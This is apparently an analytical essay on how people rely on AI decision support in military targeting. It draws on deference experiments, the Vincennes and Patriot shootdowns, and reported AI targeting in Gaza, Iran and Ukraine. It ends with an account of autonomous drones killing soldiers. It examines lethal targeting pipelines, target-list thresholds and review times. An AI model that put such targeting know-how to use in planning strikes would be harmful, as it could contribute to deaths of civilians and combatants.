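Some systems only label what a camera shows, without recommending a strike. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested such labels in August and September 2024 on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres away, using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. They were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

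In one set of clips, the person came out of a cabin in military or civilian clothes, carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The clips had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels imitated the output of software that draws a box around an object and names it, and the researchers warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they saw themselves, partly because of the warning. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, and that this may not always be true.

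If read as an ordinary logit model, the estimates for the clearer cabin clips imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera. That means they shot someone holding a camera about seven times in ten. In the clearer clips of people walking past, cadets were right about 95% of the time with either object, so labels could not have helped much. In the cabin clips with a camera, a correct label could have prevented many mistakes but apparently did not. Some cadets may have fired before they read it.

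The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero with a standard error of 0.21, so the true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.4 in either direction. For a decision that would otherwise be 50-50, an effect of 0.4 changes the probability by about ten percentage points. An effect of that size on whether soldiers shoot unarmed people would matter to an army.

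### A robot that answers at random

The strongest evidence of over-reliance comes from a deliberately uncertain task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, one with 135 students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Participants imagined they were in charge of an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from drone strikes, and asked them to take the task as seriously as they could.

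Each of the twelve trials went as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed by for 0.65 seconds each. Each had a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians.
2. One photograph returned without its symbol. The participant decided whether it had shown enemies or civilians and gave a confidence rating.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It did so at random, which the participants did not know.
4. The participant answered again, gave another confidence rating, and chose whether to fire a missile.

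When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. When it agreed, they almost never changed their answer. In the trials where it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot agreed in half the trials, and accuracy did not fall in those, so the loss over all trials was about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

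The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. It was about as persuasive on a screen as in the room, and online a machine that showed its verdict in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more: in the laboratory, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66%, compared with 49% for those who deferred to the robot. People were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the imagined deaths seriously.

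Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did trust the robot more than it deserved, but they had no way to find that out because nobody told them which answers were right. Those who took part online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable for them to follow it.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they did not recruit soldiers. An analyst who is unsure can usually look at the image again or ask for another one, while the participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. The experiments show how far people may defer to a machine when they can't check anything, but they don't show how often a targeting cell would defer to one.

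### Advice about whose lives to spare

A recommendation can also concern how much harm to accept. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied this with 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The option with the fewest deaths, about four million, sacrificed all the civilians. Saving all the civilians would have meant about six million deaths.

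After each cadet made a first choice, the adviser sent written advice to minimize total deaths. About 48% changed their choice, almost the same share for the robot as for the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, to minimize civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their first choice.

With 41 cadets in one group and 21 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference of twenty percentage points between robot and human. Every cadet also received the same advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked the same hard question again. The result should still worry anyone who wants an AI to help set a limit on civilian harm. If about half of a group change their answers when an adviser stresses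 one value, and most of those change them again when it stresses another, the limit they set may depend on which advice came last. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing values together.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes in the easier rounds, less well in the harder ones | Gave way in at most 46% of disagreements |
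| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | As above | Gave way in at most 28% of disagreements |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Better when they had detailed information | Preferred human sources to the machine |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Yes, by watching the video | No measurable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 adults | No | Gave way in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
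| Tossell and colleagues | 62 cadets | There was no right answer to check | 48% changed their choice |

The 46% and 28% figures cover advice from both the AI and the human analysts. The 28% is based on an overall switching rate of 14%. Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues report a rate of 6.5% without explaining the difference. Using that rate would put the share below 28%.

Much of the disagreement is about what "aversion" means. In the West Point experiment it means keeping one's own answer, and in the Israeli one it means preferring a human source, so a participant could show one without the other. The usual definition compares reliance with the machine's accuracy. Under that definition, rejecting the advice in the aircraft task was not a mistake on average, because the advice was right only half the time.

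Where the measures are comparable, the chance to check the machine's advice seems to affect deference most. People deferred most in Holbrook's task, where the evidence had vanished, and less in the aircraft task, where they could compare the picture with a guide. Cadets who were good at identifying aircraft deferred least. This fits what Holbrook and colleagues found about confidence, as well as the results for the Australian cadets, who could see the person for themselves, although many of them still shot at cameras.

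High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical of machines. Israeli personnel became warier of the machine as the expected civilian harm rose, but Holbrook's participants deferred to a machine most of the time despite the pictures of children. In both cases, though, people were most reluctant to follow the machine when that meant killing, since Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The risk for an army may therefore depend on which mistake the machine makes, because people would resist a machine that mistook a civilian for an enemy more than one that mistook an enemy for a civilian.

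Time pressure alone does not explain why people deferred to the machine's advice. Holbrook's participants deferred even with unlimited time, and people in the aircraft task deferred less although they had only seconds to decide. But none of these experiments reproduced the fatigue of a long shift or a queue of targets that grows while the operator thinks.

These experiments also didn't test consistently accurate advice, the condition most likely to produce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft task and in Holbrook's, the advice was no better than chance and the session ended after ten or twelve trials, so participants had no time to grow complacent. The 8.3% measured at West Point may therefore be too low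 for an operator who has worked with an accurate system for months.

### From advice to activation

Armed forces have also begun to test AI in commanders' decision-making. *Human-AI Collaboration Tested to Improve Battlefield Decision-Making*, from the trade outlet iHLS, describes DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force exercise in Las Vegas. AI again served as decision support, helping commanders process information and weigh possible courses of action.

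One result from the aircraft task is closer to a commander's decision about whether to release an autonomous weapon. West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training", against 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to an untrue claim about testing, and the supposedly tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

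The cadets could hardly have known better, and in real life a tested system usually deserves more trust. Still, they could see the aircraft and compare it with the advice. A commander who reads "extensively tested" in the briefing on a loitering munition has no target vehicle to look at yet, and can only ask who ran the tests, on what kind of road, and how many of the vehicles on it were military.

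## What investigations of air-defence accidents show

For decades, crews have supervised air-defence systems that can fire automatically. When a system shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can compare what the crew said and did with what the system recorded. Unlike participants in experiments, the crews in these accidents believed they were about to be attacked.

Some of the accidents resemble the use of an autonomous weapon more closely than others. The captain of USS Vincennes fired by turning a key after officers had advised him, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it.

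### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Its data tapes survived, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the radar record with the crew's testimony.

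The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. Flight 655 flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
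|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | A new aircraft leaving the airport | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | About 6,200 feet, climbing | Reported a military code and labelled it an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | Told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
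| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,200 to 12,000 feet, climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | Fired two missiles |

#### What the system displayed

Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point paper that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this identification. They cite Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which attributes the harm in this case to a bias against automation.

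The official inquiry contradicts the West Point paper. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Operators had to make that judgement, and they could read the aircraft's course, speed, altitude and transponder code on their consoles. The code was 6760 in Mode III, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too. These data were accurate and fitted an airliner, but the system did not identify the aircraft as one. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and the label beside the aircraft was "F-14" because a crew member had entered it.

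The F-14 label came from a separate indicator, which briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. An operator had selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the indicator's listening area stayed over the airport. The inquiry concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The first error was therefore closer to over-reliance on one machine reading than to algorithm aversion.

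#### The reports of a descent

The second error is a better example of ignoring sound data. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was losing altitude, and he was soon shouting. His own console should have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same information in front of him and did not check it. He explained that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

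Investigators never fully explained the false reports. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, also thought the petty officer might have read out the shrinking distance as if it were altitude.

Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, offered another explanation, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes in *Machine Failing* (2024). Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131. It later gave 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who looked up 4474 after that would have seen the American aircraft descending.

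The inquiry's timeline gives this explanation some support. At 10:22 an operator called up number 4474 for five seconds and found an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although Aegis never recorded it above about 385 knots. The inquiry ruled out two aircraft sharing the new number, but that finding doesn't show what happened with the old one.

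#### How long the captain had

Seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, but Fogarty calculated that Captain Will Rogers had only about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. General George Crist, who was the first to review Fogarty's report, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers spent much of the time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

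The task force commander could have refused permission to attack, but he had no live data link to check the ship's identification of the aircraft. He agreed to the attack and told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it because the aircraft was still approaching without answering and would have remained "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

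On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, some of the crew thought the aircraft was a commercial flight, and the captain judged it no threat. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet, its lack of radar emissions and the limited ability of an F-14 to attack ships. This suggests the available evidence could support a calmer judgement. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

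### The loss of a British Tornado

In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system itself misclassified the target. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the battery's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming directly at the crew. Patriot classified such missiles by their flight profile and the absence of a friendly transponder reply. The criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend towards its base.

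The Tornado did not reply to the electronic challenge, probably because its transponder had lost power. The cockpit gave no warning of some power failures, so the crew did not know. The missile battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado if its whole transponder had failed.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. This is longer than the ten seconds often quoted as the time Patriot crews had for a veto that year, though the two figures may measure different intervals. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but not the particular threat from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

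Nobody outside the battery was well placed to correct the crew. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence without asking permission.

The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The commander of a loitering munition faces a similar choice about how broad a target profile to use. A broad profile is riskiest where real targets are rare.

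### The loss of a US Navy F/A-18

Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by adding a human check. They put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), this arrangement contributed to the next accident, about a week later.

Electromagnetic interference caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

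The missile then searched for a target with its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Of all the cases, this one is the closest to a commander activating an autonomous weapon. Nobody chose the F/A-18 or approved an attack on it. The tactical director's order activated the weapon, although he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The extra human step let people check again, but it relied on everyone understanding what would happen on the word "ready".

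The tactical director could also have ended the engagement after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since he doubts the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. Afterwards the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission.

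### Hawley's work on Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the accidents. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower and busier airspace, where misidentification was much more likely. Early guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

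In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to handle step by step. It came away with great confidence in the mode. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the problems automation could cause. A technical specialist from the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

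Hawley's main conclusion is that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into "a de facto fully automated system". The crew may have a switch to stop an attack but not know when to use it. He reports that for twenty years officials considered the legal requirement for "positive human control" satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

He proposes demanding training in which crews learn from experience where the system is reliable and where it needs checking, and practise on hard cases instead of repeating set drills. By 2017 the Army had begun to teach trainees how to question Patriot's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

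Hawley does not want people to approve every shot, because a crew that distrusted the automation could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles. He admits that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting how many or when. *Patriot Wars* is Hawley's personal account, and he has a reason to stress how foreseeable the accidents were, since the Army had ignored his warnings. However, the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and trust in the system.

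### The comparison of Patriot and Aegis

The CSET report by Kahn and colleagues compares how the Army managed Patriot with how the Navy managed Aegis. It describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. It attributes such differences to organisations' doctrine, training, certification and procedures. It also uses Airbus and Boeing aircraft to discuss the effects of interface design. The report recommends that organisations review their policies whenever the technology changes, and warns that even good policies will not prevent every accident, particularly under stress.

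Telling people to trust machines more, or less, is poor general advice, as two accidents show. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false classification, and less trust in the computer might have saved the aircraft. More trust might have saved the airliner shot down by the Vincennes, because the ship's crew overlooked accurate altitude data and believed a colleague.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of doctrine, though, because the two services used different machines for different tasks, fifteen years apart. "A bias towards the human" also doesn't fully describe the Vincennes case, where a misleading indicator started the misidentification.

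The accidents all lacked an independent check. The task force commander in 1988 depended on information from the Vincennes. The crew of the battery that hit the Tornado could not see the wider air picture, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case was responding to the same false track as the batteries. A second person adds little protection without different information and enough time to use it.

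### Procurement and software development

Ding's *Machine Failing* traces the accidents further back, to how the armed forces buy software. Existing theories mostly concern what happens once a system is in use. According to one, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. According to another, well-run organisations can prevent them. Ding argues that both theories neglect decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years earlier.

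The American military has usually developed software using a "waterfall" model. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end. Ding identifies three ways this causes accidents: designers produce confusing interfaces, fail to discover how people will actually use the system, and learn of faults only when redesign has become too expensive.

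Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA, said in an interview that he had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor in a single meeting of a few hours. After the accident, Crowe recommended examining a display of "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

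Patriot also had known faults that were not fixed in time. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force found that the system's poor performance in telling friend from foe had already appeared in exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. In 1991 a timing error that grew the longer the system ran had stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

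Training alone may not be enough, for the reason Ding gives. An officer can't add a missing altitude indicator on the morning of a mission, but can ask for the list of known faults and ask whether the developers expected anyone to use the weapon in the way now planned.

It is harder to show that waterfall development caused the accidents. Ding selected three accidents and one success. The success was software that the Air Force developed in repeated rounds with its users, and it helped to plan the 2021 Kabul airlift but did not fire weapons. A stronger test would compare accident rates across many weapons developed in different ways. The Vincennes crew might also have misread a climb indicator if their consoles had shown one, since they misreported an altitude that the consoles did show.

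### The limits of accident inquiries

These inquiries record what people did when they thought they might die, which surveys and experiments cannot do. But analysts could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their own consoles, so the tapes show what information was available but not what those officers looked at.

Several crew members wrongly remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when they fired. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the aircraft's altitude as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The first public account contained similar errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing within the corridor.

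Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the military's inquiry into the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 and concluded that Iran bore the principal responsibility. Armed forces that investigate themselves may also examine operators more closely than procurement. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers, the ship's captain, in the 153-page report and none to RCA, the main contractor for its Aegis combat system.

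A more basic problem is that investigators rarely study the occasions when a similar crew held its fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers Flight 655, the Patriot losses, and the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Such cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often it fails. Hawley counts the two aircraft that Patriot shot down among its 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003. That is too few for a reliable error rate, and the count leaves out every false alarm that a crew caught in time.

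According to the Vincennes inquiry, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the accident. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region each week. Crews may have learned to expect that an aircraft they were challenging was almost certainly military. Nobody can tell from the accident alone how many other crews had the same expectation and still checked the altitude.

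Patriot and Aegis also used older technology. They followed rules that engineers had written, so the British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met. Investigators might not be able to do the same for a weapon that uses a neural network.

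## What is reported from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

No published inquiry into the current wars compares with those into the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, where investigators could replay a ship's data tapes or list the criteria a radar had applied. Public knowledge comes mostly from officers and officials who talk to journalists, companies that sell the systems, and wreckage. In Gaza and Iran, software recommended targets and people reportedly approved them, so Lavender, Gospel and Maven are decision-support systems. In two attacks in Ukraine, drones reportedly picked their own targets after launch, which makes them autonomous weapons.

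### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters, as Kahn and colleagues note in their West Point paper. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By this account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check catches a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian the software has mistaken for a fighter.

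The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's 2024 reporting, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and therefore Israel's rules of engagement. They say this in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so it is a weak reason to dismiss what the officers described.

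The two accounts are also easier to reconcile than the footnote suggests. According to +972, the army allowed officers to rely widely on Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. +972 also reported that commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior fighter. If these reports are accurate, officers hurried their approvals because senior commanders had decided that a 10% error rate was tolerable.

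#### Why the threshold matters

A system that rates people needs a threshold, the score above which a person counts as a possible target. Suppose 1,000 people score above a strict threshold and 50 of them are not fighters. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold, which adds another 1,000 people, 300 of whom are not fighters. The list has doubled, but the number of mistakes has risen sevenfold, from 50 to 350. An operator who sees one name at a time may not notice any change.

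More time would help the operator only if there were other evidence to check. If the file contains only the data that produced the score, the operator may reach the same answer in an hour as in 20 seconds. The operator would need an independent source, such as a recent photograph or an analyst who knows the family, and the authority to reject a name that satisfies the rules.

Commanders also determine how long officers can spend on each name, through the staff they assign and the deadline they set. Checking 2,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one officer about 11 hours, so an army that assigns one officer and wants the list by evening has in effect chosen the 20-second check. At five minutes each, the same list would take one officer 167 hours, or ten officers about 17.

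Training operators to resist automation bias would do little about a threshold set too low. Operators could show no such bias, as in the replica experiments with Israeli personnel, and still approve many unlawful strikes. When commanders set a threshold and a limit on civilian deaths, they make a decision much like choosing an autonomous weapon's target profile, because both cover people the commanders will never consider individually. With Lavender, however, an officer still receives a name to consider and can reject it.

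### Maven and the pace of the war on Iran

In the 2026 war on Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Staff can then plan a strike in the same program by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

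The United States and Israel began the war with Iran on 28 February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026, Newsweek) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said there were 2,000 strikes in 48 hours and credited the technology and the troops, according to Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*.

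Maven had already saved much labour before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also write that targeting became 100 times faster. But 100 is also the ratio of 2,000 to twenty, so the figure may describe labour rather than time.

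The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone orders a strike. *Special Report*, a Janes article by Rozouvan based on conversations with Palantir's representatives, describes software that connects the sensor to the weapon after an operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support, since nothing happens without approval. Rozouvan does not report that American forces used this arrangement against Iran.

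How long the reviews took is unknown. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this can't be compared with Lavender's 20 seconds per target because reviewers work in parallel. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had 29 minutes for each target. They could also have reviewed bases and other fixed sites weeks before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small". That may well be true of targets that appeared during the fighting, but the number of strikes does not prove it.

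Feldstein also said that targeting systems produce as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. A commander who wants to keep up the pace at that point has to accept less certain or less important targets. There is no public evidence that American commanders did so, but measuring success by the number of targets gives them a reason to.

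### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and the Arms Control Association reports more than 170. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

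#### Who carried out the strike

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike on the school. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth would not repeat this and said only that the strike was under investigation, Gizmodo reported. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. The newspaper had collected satellite images, social media posts and verified videos, which indicated that a precision strike damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base beside it. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the inquiry's initial direction to the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

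The images and the officials' accounts are therefore strong evidence of American responsibility. The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

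#### Outdated intelligence

The best-supported explanation is that the targeting data were old. NPR (2026) reported that an earlier map of targets showed the school building as part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, but that a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. If the Americans were still using that classification, it had been wrong for at least nine years.

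People could have found the mistake. Semafor notes that public information showed a school on the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Specialists can compare old and new images to find such changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked them to. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

#### Ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI

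The other two explanations are less certain. O'Connor writes that several media reports, citing US officials, blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot check what the warnings contained, who received them, or whether they arrived in time to stop the strike.

Other officials disputed the part about AI, telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common kind of human mistake in war. Semafor's sources also blamed people. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human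 had probably made the final decision.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this, because the best evidence would be Maven's own records and the unpublished inquiry. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggests that Maven used an incorrect database entry that nobody had updated for years, and that the entry then passed through rapid targeting without verification. Palantir's statement is compatible with this account, in which the software worked as intended but both it and the officer who approved the target relied on the same outdated entry.

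The New York Times reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

Blaming only humans or only AI is too simple for such a chain. If the heise account is right, a human made the final decision but relied too much on a computer, so Petraeus and the critics could both be correct. The human check failed because the person checking had no independent information, which is also why second opinions failed in the air-defence accidents.

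Maven's accuracy at recognising objects probably has little to do with what happened in Minab. According to Military Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put that accuracy at about 60%, falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures measure how well objects in images are identified. Even a perfect recognition program would have identified the building in Minab correctly and still not shown that it had become a school.

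Safeguards that address the age of the information would be more useful. The planning screen could show when someone last confirmed what a building was for. Command could require a check against new satellite images for any site not confirmed within about a year, even if that meant fewer strikes on the first day. The Pentagon's findings might reveal whether Maven displayed such a date and whether Central Command had such a rule.

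### The drone test near Bakhmut

Ukraine also uses decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations. Two drone attacks were different because, as far as anyone has reported, no person approved the particular target.

The first took place near Bakhmut in 2024 and became widely known in 2026 through New Scientist and Ars Technica, which described it in June as a one-time test. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, retells it. Ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two Russian soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will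 be dead".

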